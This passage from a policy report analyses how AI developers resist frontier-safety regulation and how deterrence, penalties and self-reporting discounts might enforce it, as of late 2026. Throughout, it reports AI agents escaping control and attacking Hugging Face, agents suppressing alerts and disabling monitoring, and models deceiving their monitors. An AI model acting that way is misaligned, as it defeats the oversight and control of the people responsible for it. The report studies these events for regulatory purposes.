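The two Californian bills differed greatly in how much they would have restricted developers' decisions. SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required developers to create governance programmes before training began and to carry out risk assessments, subject to outside audit, before using or releasing a model. Developers would also have had to keep the ability to shut a model down. Meta, Google, OpenAI and several venture capital firms opposed the bill. One of their main complaints was that it would discourage companies from releasing models openly by holding developers responsible for what other people did with a model.

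In August 2024 Scott Wiener, the bill's author, tried to reduce the opposition by accepting what he called "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, as ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and 'water down' California's AI regulation* reports. One replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and another limited the Attorney General's power to seek civil penalties. Meta was less interested in amendments; its representative had called the bill "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

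The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models whether or not they were deployed "in high-risk environments" (quoted in *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*). The industry's campaign probably influenced him, but the veto does not show how much, since a governor who wanted to protect California's technology sector could have vetoed the bill without it. His stated objection cannot fully explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, because that law also selects models by the computing power used to train them.

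SB 53 began as a much lighter bill and became lighter still. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that the legislature made "to address opposition concerns":

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which a developer counts as large | $100 million | $500 million |
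| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories required no actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Adjusting which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
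| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

Legislators accepted a narrower definition of an incident in a late negotiation. Within a year, the state concluded that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold, though the earlier wording might well have covered it. The state therefore had no right to a report on the kind of event that the law's supporters had worried about.

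These concessions won little open support from the industry. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it, and three other associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest text. Gizmodo also reported opposition from the Consumer Technology Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The concessions may have mattered more to the governor, whose signature the bill needed.

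The concessions that the industry won in California did not bind other states. Illinois has since required the annual audit that California dropped, and New York and Illinois both set higher penalties for repeated violations. The industry may have to win the same concession in one legislature after another, which helps explain its interest in a single federal law.

### Refusing the European code

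The EU's voluntary code of practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation.

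On Oliver's scale, Meta defied the code and xAI compromised. Neither broke the law by doing so, but the Act binds providers whether or not they sign. A company that rejects the code must show by other means that it meets the same obligations. Refusing the code therefore gives the AI Office more work, because it has to judge a method the company designed instead of checking it against an agreed text. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to compel companies to answer its questions, so refusing now carries more legal risk than it did when Meta announced its refusal.

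xAI's choice is informative because it accepted the chapter closest to an evaluation duty and rejected those on copyright and transparency. The objections of that company, at least, were not mainly about testing for catastrophic risk. The Office can hold xAI to the safety chapter while it argues with the company about the rest.

### Political spending

Companies can also try to influence who writes the rules. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, according to a New York Times report cited in *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. The pledge is up to 200 times the maximum fine under SB 53. The threat of such spending may deter even legislators whom the committees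 never campaign against.

The results so far are discouraging for the industry. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Voters had many other reasons to change the majority, and the industry also supported some Democrats, so this is weak evidence that the industry's spending failed. But it does suggest that opposing AI regulation has become riskier for candidates.

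### Lawsuits and compelled speech

Reporting duties are unusually exposed to one constitutional challenge in the United States, because they require a company to say something. The argument has five premises:

1. The First Amendment protects a company's freedom not to speak as well as its freedom to speak.
2. A law that makes a developer write and publish a risk assessment compels it to speak.
3. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such a law, which means that it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. They are more lenient when the law requires only factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own products.
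4. A statement about catastrophic risk is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, since experts disagree about how likely such risks are and how to measure them.
5. The state could protect the public with less interference in speech, for example by testing the models itself.

If all five premises are true, the duty is probably unconstitutional. The first is settled law, and the second is hard to deny for published documents. The third summarises a line of Supreme Court cases that includes *Zauderer* (1985), which created the lenient test for factual disclosures, and *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which limited it. The dispute is mostly about the fourth and fifth.

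Developers can support the fourth argument, which rests on free speech, with two decisions of the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it rejected a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments were to go to the Attorney General rather than the public, so confidential filing does not by itself answer the argument.

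However, both cases concerned opinions about other people's lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. It also lets developers describe their own approach and does not require them to agree that their models are dangerous. The date of an incident, the tests developers ran and the results are facts about their own products. A duty to predict the likelihood of a catastrophe would be harder to defend. Legislators therefore have reason to ask for facts and methods first, and for judgements only where they need them. Evaluation duties may be safer still, because testing a model is conduct rather than speech. SB 53's reliance on disclosure made it easier to pass but may have left it more open to this challenge.

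xAI made a compelled-speech claim in December 2025, when it sued over AB 2013, a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case proceeded. xAI and the Justice Department also sued over Colorado's AI Act, which regulates the use of AI in important decisions about people. Colorado replaced that Act in May 2026 with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The state had already postponed the Act under political pressure, so the suits may have been only part of the reason. Still, a company can benefit from a lawsuit that never reaches judgment if the legislature would rather amend the law than defend it.

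### The push for preemption

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, could remove several state regimes at once. Ceiling preemption prevents states from setting stricter rules than the federal one, while floor preemption displaces only weaker state rules.

Congress first rejected the broadest proposal to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

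The president then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that states whose rules count as "onerous" also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force must persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The statement is still a proposal, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the Commission has no such power.

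Direct political pressure worked better in Utah. HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans and incident reports, with the same computing threshold as the Californian law. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator in the primary and plans to reintroduce the proposal.

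In Congress, the argument has moved from blocking state rules to replacing them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, and required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A group of 203 state legislators objected to the freeze, as did the country's main trade union federation, which is quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

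Obernolte and Trahan introduced the parts on frontier safety as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. As introduced, the bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models and report incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also need frameworks and outside audits. Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would apparently have covered the attack on Hugging Face. In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects that make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Preemption can therefore come with federal rules that demand more than some of the state laws they displace.

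Since the election the terms have become less favourable to the industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may proceed without him. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By early December the House had not passed the bill and Trahan had not released the full revised text. Unless both houses pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters must reintroduce it. The president could also veto a version that leaves stricter state laws in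 place. Developers covered by the state laws should therefore assume for now that the duties will apply.

### Promising enough to prevent a law

Firms may also avoid a binding rule by voluntarily doing some of what it would require. In a model published in 2000 by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, firms first choose how much to restrain themselves. Citizens who would benefit from regulation then decide whether to organise and lobby for it, which is costly. If they do, they and the firms compete to influence the rule.

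A simplified version shows the logic. Let B(v) be the benefit that citizens get from the voluntary measure, B(r) the benefit from the rule they could win, and F the cost of organising to win it. Citizens have no reason to organise if

B(v) ≥ B(r) − F.

Suppose the rule is worth 100 to citizens and organising to win it costs them 30. A voluntary measure worth 70 is then enough to stop them organising. The firms avoid providing the other 30 and save their own lobbying costs, while the citizens are no worse off than if they had fought and won. If organising costs only 10, the firms must offer 90. Maxwell and his co-authors found support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Emissions fell faster in American states with more members of conservation groups, and so a stronger threat of regulation.

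The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks like an attempt of this kind. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

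The timing fits the model. The attack on Hugging Face gave campaigners a concrete example and made it easier for them to gain attention. The companies then promised outside audits, a requirement that had been dropped from SB 53 a year earlier. But the companies may also have signed to please the president, or because some of their leaders wanted stronger controls anyway.

Under the model, pressure for a law should also fall if the offer is good enough, but so far it has not. Within two months California sued OpenAI and proposed further legislation, New York announced a specialised enforcement unit, and Trahan drafted a stricter federal bill. Two months is a short test, and Trump may yet cite the accord as a reason to veto that bill. But the accord differs from the model because a company that promises an audit can still delay it, define it narrowly or abandon it, whereas a factory that installs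 a filter has already reduced its pollution. Citizens who doubt the promise will value it much less than a binding rule. Evidence that the promise is being kept would include the auditor's name, the terms of its access and its first report.

Voluntary measures can make a law easier to pass. When the California State Senate announced SB 53, it presented the bill as codifying commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, to "establish a level playing field". Once several companies have published safety frameworks, it is hard for any of them to argue that the task is impossible.

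### Which objections a regulator can meet

The industry's most practical objection is to duplicate reporting, since engineers still trying to contain an incident may have to help prepare several different reports on it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that OpenAI, in a letter to Governor Newsom, proposed that California treat any company that complied with a federal or international framework as compliant with state rules. Regulators could adopt much of this approach, known as mutual recognition, by accepting a common form.

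Regulators should accept compliance with another jurisdiction's rules for individual duties, not for whole regimes. The EU's deadlines may be a good substitute for California's, but its definition of an incident is based on harm and can omit a deceptive model that a state would want to know about. If California accepted compliance with the European rules for everything, it would give up the part of its law that covers such models. The patchwork of rules is also smaller for frontier developers than the industry's figures imply. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but these cover every use of AI, and the three frontier laws share most of their definitions.

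Developers' objection that reporting would expose their secrets has merit. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, and a description of safeguards or training methods could help a rival. Confidential filing and justified redactions keep such details from the public, but a state office that holds incident reports from every developer would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to reports about developers' internal use of their models to staff with a specific need. A regulator could go further and inspect the most sensitive evidence on the developer's premises, keeping only a record of what its inspectors saw. A company that still refuses under those conditions is objecting to oversight as well as disclosure.

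The design of the rules can only partly answer the objection that evaluation science is immature. Many dangerous capabilities have no agreed test, and a law that prescribed one could oblige developers to keep using it after better methods appeared. An auditor without accepted standards may also give false reassurance. California's legislators first responded by delaying the audit requirement until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, and then removed it. Regulators can require developers to explain their methods and uncertainties, and can update official guidance every year. But whether to restrict a model when the tests are inconclusive is a political choice about who should bear the risk. The objection is much weaker against reporting duties. Thomas Woodside, a leading supporter of SB 53, defended transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy", since regulators can learn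 which tests work only if developers tell them what happened.

The cost of new rules to smaller rivals is generally a serious concern. Much of the cost of legal and reporting work is fixed, so a rule that barely affects Google could consume much of a startup's budget and protect the largest firms from competition. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned that small businesses might withdraw from states with difficult rules. The frontier laws already avoid most of this problem by reserving their heavier duties for developers with high revenue. Part of the remaining problem is that a company with billions in investment and little revenue can train a dangerous model and still count as small. The FRONTIER Act would address that by also considering how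 much a developer spends on AI.

Other objections are about whether to regulate at all, or who should do it. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the June draft, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. Some opponents think catastrophic risks are too speculative to justify any special duty, and others believe the First Amendment forbids compulsory risk statements however the state words them. Legislatures and courts have to decide these questions, because no filing system will satisfy the people who raise them.

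An official can often tell whether a company objects to a rule's details or to the rule itself by asking it for replacement text. The three associations that opposed SB 53 "unless amended" had left room for an agreement, at least formally. When an opponent calls a bill unfixable, further concessions will probably weaken the rule without ending the opposition.

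## Deterrence by detection and penalty

Deterrence works when a developer complies because the penalty it can expect for a breach exceeds what it would gain from one. The frontier laws differ greatly in how well they meet this condition. They are also largely untested, since by early December 2026 there was no public record of any authority seeking a penalty under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from older reporting duties, including one that medical researchers widely ignored while the available fines went unused.

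### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). An offender compares the gain from an offence with the punishment, multiplied by the probability of suffering it. A firm that cares only about its expected profit will obey when

p × F > g,

where p is the probability of punishment, F is the penalty and g is the gain from the breach.

A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion could gain $100 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a few weeks early. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a single fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught, because it would still come out $99 million ahead. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion for this company, which is enough to deter it if the probability of punishment exceeds about 8%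 (100/1,200).

That threshold is harder to reach than it may seem, because p is the probability that the authority learns of the breach, collects enough evidence, decides to act and then wins. If each step has an even chance of success, p is only about 6%. The Commission may also fine less than the maximum. A fine of 0.5% of turnover, or $200 million, would deter this developer only if p were above 50%.

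Doubt about what the law covers lowers p further. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's attacks by AI agents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face. If a developer's lawyers give the official's reading a 50% chance in court, they will halve their estimate of p.

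Real companies are less calculating than Becker's model assumes. Many people obey the law without working out their chances of being caught, and an engineer who skips a test to meet a deadline may never have heard of the fine. Becker's condition is most useful for checking whether a penalty would deter a firm that had no other reason to comply.

### Counting violations

A penalty "per violation" depends on what the court counts as one violation. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if the court counted one violation for each of the three releases, or $12 million if it counted each release's four missing tiers separately. Neither sum would deter the developer in the example. If California had a 50% chance of proving its case, the case would have to cover 200 violations for the expected penalty to match the developer's gain of $100 million.

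How violations are counted matters even more in California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, where the state seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If the court counted the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged, the maximum would be about $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 or so agents that allegedly took part in the attack, according to IBTimes UK, the maximum would be about $3.5 million. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers. If a million customers had received a misleading assurance and the court counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion. These totals are illustrative, and judges have wide discretion to go lower. Still, in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading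 communication.

Legislators can remove much of this uncertainty by defining what counts as a single violation. If a law counted each model and each missing assessment separately, and added a daily penalty until the developer published the assessments, the developer could calculate in advance how much it would owe for not publishing them.

### Orders that change conduct

Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission may restrict a model's availability in the EU as well as fine its provider. An order restricting availability can cost a developer far more than a fine.

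If complying with an order costs the firm O, the condition becomes p × (F + O) > g. The table applies this condition to the same developer and the same gain of $100 million.

| Illustrative sanction | Total cost to the firm | Probability of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation at the maximum | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| 12 SB 53 violations at the maximum | $12 million | Cannot deter |
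| EU fine of 0.5% of turnover | $200 million | Above 50% |
| $1 million fine plus an order that costs $999 million in delayed sales | $1 billion | Above 10% |
| EU fine of 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | Above about 8% |

Such an order costs the developer more when the model is more valuable, so legislators do not have to guess the right penalty amount years in advance. However, a developer may already have replaced the model by the time a court rules, and judges are reluctant to shut down a product that millions of people use.

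Making a firm surrender its profits, as California wants OpenAI to do, deters poorly by itself. A developer that gains $100 million from a breach and has a 30% chance of having to return it still expects to keep $70 million on average. Unless detection is certain, the state needs to add a further penalty. To deter this developer, the state would have to impose a fine of more than $233 million in addition to repayment.

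### Who finds out

Detection is easiest when an incident has a victim outside the company. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms have often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a model that deceives its monitors on the company's own servers, so detection is least likely for the internal problems that the state laws' quarterly summaries are supposed to reveal.

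In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A larger fine for late reports would do little to fix that lack of knowledge, but a duty to monitor the agents might help.

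Both California and the EU are trying to improve their chances of detecting violations. *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes the Attorney General's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

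A single penalty can also change what other firms expect. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills, which must regularly report their own discharges into rivers. In the year after an additional fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds, largely because mills that had not been fined also changed their behaviour. With only a handful of frontier developers, every legal department would study the first penalty closely. But inspectors can check a mill's figures by sampling the river, and falsifying those reports is a crime. A fine for missing AI paperwork might lead other developers to file the paperwork and do nothing more.

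### Why honest reporting needs a discount

Unlike a speed limit, a reporting duty has the problem that an honest firm supplies the evidence against itself. Under SB 53, an incident is not itself a violation, but a full report of one may show that the developer broke its own safety framework, which is a violation. The same facts may also support claims under other laws.

California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own count of losses of control, as did Bonta's public statements. The complaint also relies on findings that OpenAI published, including one in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state can reasonably argue that OpenAI was hardly open, since it accuses the company of withholding the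 details of most incidents. Even so, a cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer to count fewer incidents.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out in 1994 how an authority can punish violations and still make confession worthwhile. Suppose a firm has committed a violation that carries a penalty F, and the authority will discover it with probability p if the firm stays silent. Silence then costs the firm pF on average. Let R be the reduced penalty for a firm that reports. The firm will report if

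R ≤ pF.

A firm that reports its own violation should pay no more than a fraction p of the full penalty, where p is the chance of discovery, so the discount must be at least 1 − p. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the discount must be at least 90%, and a firm facing a fine of $1.2 billion would report if the reduced fine were no more than $120 million.

Such a large discount need not encourage violations. If the authority sets R at or slightly below pF, a firm deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay practically the same amount whether it later confesses or stays silent, so deterrence is almost unchanged. Kaplow and Shavell identified two benefits: the authority saves the cost of finding the firms that report, and those firms exchange an uncertain large penalty for a certain small one. A risk-averse firm might accept a slightly smaller discount.

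Their basic model leaves out the other consequences of disclosure, which can be much larger than the fine. Let L stand for these losses, such as private lawsuits and lost customers. A firm that reports suffers them for certain, while a silent firm suffers them only if someone finds out. Let N be an extra penalty for concealment. The firm now reports if

R + L ≤ p(F + N + L),

which rearranges to

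R ≤ p(F + N) − (1 − p)L.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the fine is $1 million, the other losses are $20 million and the chance of discovery is 10%. Without a penalty for concealment, the right-hand side is minus $17.9 million, so even after cancelling the whole fine, the state would have to pay the developer almost $18 million to report. Alternatively, it could waive the fine for firms that report and add a penalty of $179 million for those that conceal. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would reduce the concealment penalty needed to $19 million.

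The state laws do the opposite of what this calculation implies. California's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million, the same as for other violations, and SB 53 sets no discount for a developer that reports its own breach. The EU can punish concealment more heavily. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that each information request to a provider of general-purpose models must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and that the maximum is 3% of turnover, the same as for breaking the underlying duty. Authorities can also use their discretion to punish concealment more heavily. American regulators, for example, penalised the robotaxi company Cruise for leaving facts out of its account of a crash.

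Kaplow and Shavell also assumed that a firm knows when it has broken a rule. But a firm may choose to look for problems less if finding them gives it more to report and exposes it to more punishment. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the evaluation organisation METR has told Congress that many frontier AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. A company that made these monitors less sensitive would receive fewer alerts and so have fewer incidents to report.

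The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to reward companies for both looking for violations and reporting them. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, although the EPA may still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that meets the other conditions but finds the violation by chance gets 75% off the punitive part. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies disclosed under the policy were mostly minor, and many were record-keeping failures. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action. A discount seems to work best on firms that already think the regulator is watching them, and the worst violations may still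 go unreported.

### Clinical trials and the unused fine

Clinical trials offer a long test of mandatory reporting without punishment. Sponsors, the companies and universities responsible for trials, used to publish favourable results and withhold unfavourable ones, which could mislead doctors about a treatment. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors to register most drug and medical device trials after the earliest phase on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post summary results there, generally within a year of completion. The government could withhold grants from sponsors that failed to do so, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine them up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation.

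At first, most sponsors did not comply on time. Monique Anderson and colleagues (2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and that the law probably covered, and found that sponsors had reported results within a year for 13% of them. Some sponsors may have had a valid reason for delay, because the law allowed extensions and its scope was unclear. A detailed regulation that took effect in 2017 settled many of these questions.

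Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) then measured compliance under the clearer rule. They downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. The public records contained completion dates and any certificates of delay, so they could check each trial without the sponsor's cooperation. Sponsors had reported 41% of the trials on time and 64% at some point. Compliance stopped improving after July 2018, and the government had not fined anyone.

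The gap between 13% and 41% suggests that a clearer, more visible duty can improve compliance without fines, although the two studies selected their trials differently. Compliance later levelled off, which suggests that this effect has limits. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for industry as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and almost twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. All of them faced the same unused fine, so it cannot explain these differences. Large companies probably complied more often because they had staff and routines for the task.

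The government slowly increased enforcement after the study. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that officials had wrongly excused the sponsors of many older trials from reporting. The FDA published its guidance on fines that August, and in April 2021 it issued its first formal notice of non-compliance, to Acceleron Pharma. By then it had sent more than 40 preliminary letters to other sponsors. Reshma Ramachandran, Christopher Morten and Joseph Ross (2021) found that most recipients of such letters submitted their results, usually within weeks. By the end of 2024 the FDA had still not announced a fine.

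The letters worked quickly, but the procedure gives sponsors a reason to wait. The daily fine starts only if a sponsor fails to correct the violation within 30 days of a formal notice. A sponsor can ignore the deadline until the FDA writes, then post the results and pay no fine. New York's daily penalty for developers that fail to register also requires notice and a hearing first, so it could encourage similar delay if DIGIT is slow to send notices.

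Frontier developers resemble the large drug companies in this study more than the universities, which is a reason to expect them to file their documents. It is harder to know what they will leave out. An official can see from the register that a trial ended without results being reported, and can also see when a developer releases a model without a transparency report. But no register lists the incidents a developer should have reported. A study of SB 53 like DeVito's could therefore measure compliance with the duty to publish but would reveal very little about compliance with the duty to report incidents.

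### Objections to relying on fines

The legal scholar John Coffee argued in 1981 that some corporations are almost impossible to deter with fines, because when detection is unlikely, the fine has to be many times the gain and may exceed what the firm can pay. He called this the deterrence trap. With a 1% chance of punishment, deterring the developer in the earlier example would take a fine of more than $10 billion, a quarter of its turnover and far above the EU's maximum. Coffee also warned that the cost of very large fines falls partly on employees, creditors and customers who had no part in the offence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States, collapsed after its conviction in 2002 for obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained.

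When the fine needed to deter a violation is more than a company can pay, the most direct remedy is to raise the probability of detection, so that a smaller fine is enough. John Coffee also proposed an "equity fine", in which the company issues new shares to a fund for victims. This dilutes existing shareholders but doesn't reduce the company's cash, so it would suit developers whose shares are worth far more than their cash holdings. If the state held the shares, however, it would profit from the success of a company it regulates. A court could also restrict one unsafe model without restricting the developer's other products.

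A small fine can also increase the behaviour it penalises, as Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels (a few dollars) for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled at these six and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, parents had felt obliged to be punctual until the fine led them to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

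A $1 million fine could have the same effect on a developer that now files reports out of a sense of duty. But the Haifa fine was tiny, the parents knew the staff personally, and the study does not show that a large fine would have failed. Companies, unlike parents, also have lawyers who treat any violation of law as serious, whatever the fine. To keep a fine from becoming a price, the authority can require the firm to comply even after paying, and can raise the fine for each repeat violation. New York and Illinois partly do this by tripling the maximum fine for later violations.

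Finally, a government may be reluctant to punish a firm on which it depends heavily. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a multibillion-dollar state budget deficit into a surplus. Banks have benefited from similar dependence. In 2012 the American authorities chose not to prosecute HSBC for failures that let drug cartels launder money through the bank, and settled for $1.9 billion. The following year, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks were difficult to prosecute because they were so large that doing so could damage the economy.

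California sued OpenAI in the same year as the windfall, so the state's dependence on the industry does not give a developer complete immunity, though it may influence the terms on which the state settles. Other authorities have less at stake. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the same attack. The EU gains much less from the industry's growth, but it must consider its relations with Washington. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* warns that formal proceedings could increase tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

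### The record by December 2026

California has sued a frontier developer in what Reuters described as the first case any state had filed over the cyberattacks. The state did not use its frontier AI law, SB 53, which is absent from the caption of the Attorney General's complaint. This is unsurprising, since the state considers the attack to have fallen below that law's reporting threshold. The Midas Project's accusations about OpenAI's safety frameworks fit SB 53 better, but they have not led to any public enforcement action. In New York and Illinois, the duties with the largest penalties have not yet taken effect.

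The EU has gone further in enforcing its own AI rules, though it too has imposed no penalty. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026 (Mätzler gives the date as 24 August, Mondaq as the 29th). Some asked about safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. In October, according to Bloomberg, the Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations. On 6 November it asked both for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

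KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the answers. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that a request for information is always the first step and that an investigation may follow.

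## Starting with persuasion and escalating to sanctions

The Commission's practice of asking questions before it opens an investigation closely matches the approach that the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should start with persuasion, escalate if the firm keeps breaking the rule, and relent once it complies. In Becker's model, the firm decides whether to obey by weighing the expected penalty, and responsive regulation adds a regulator that chooses its next step based on how the firm behaves.

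### The enforcement pyramid

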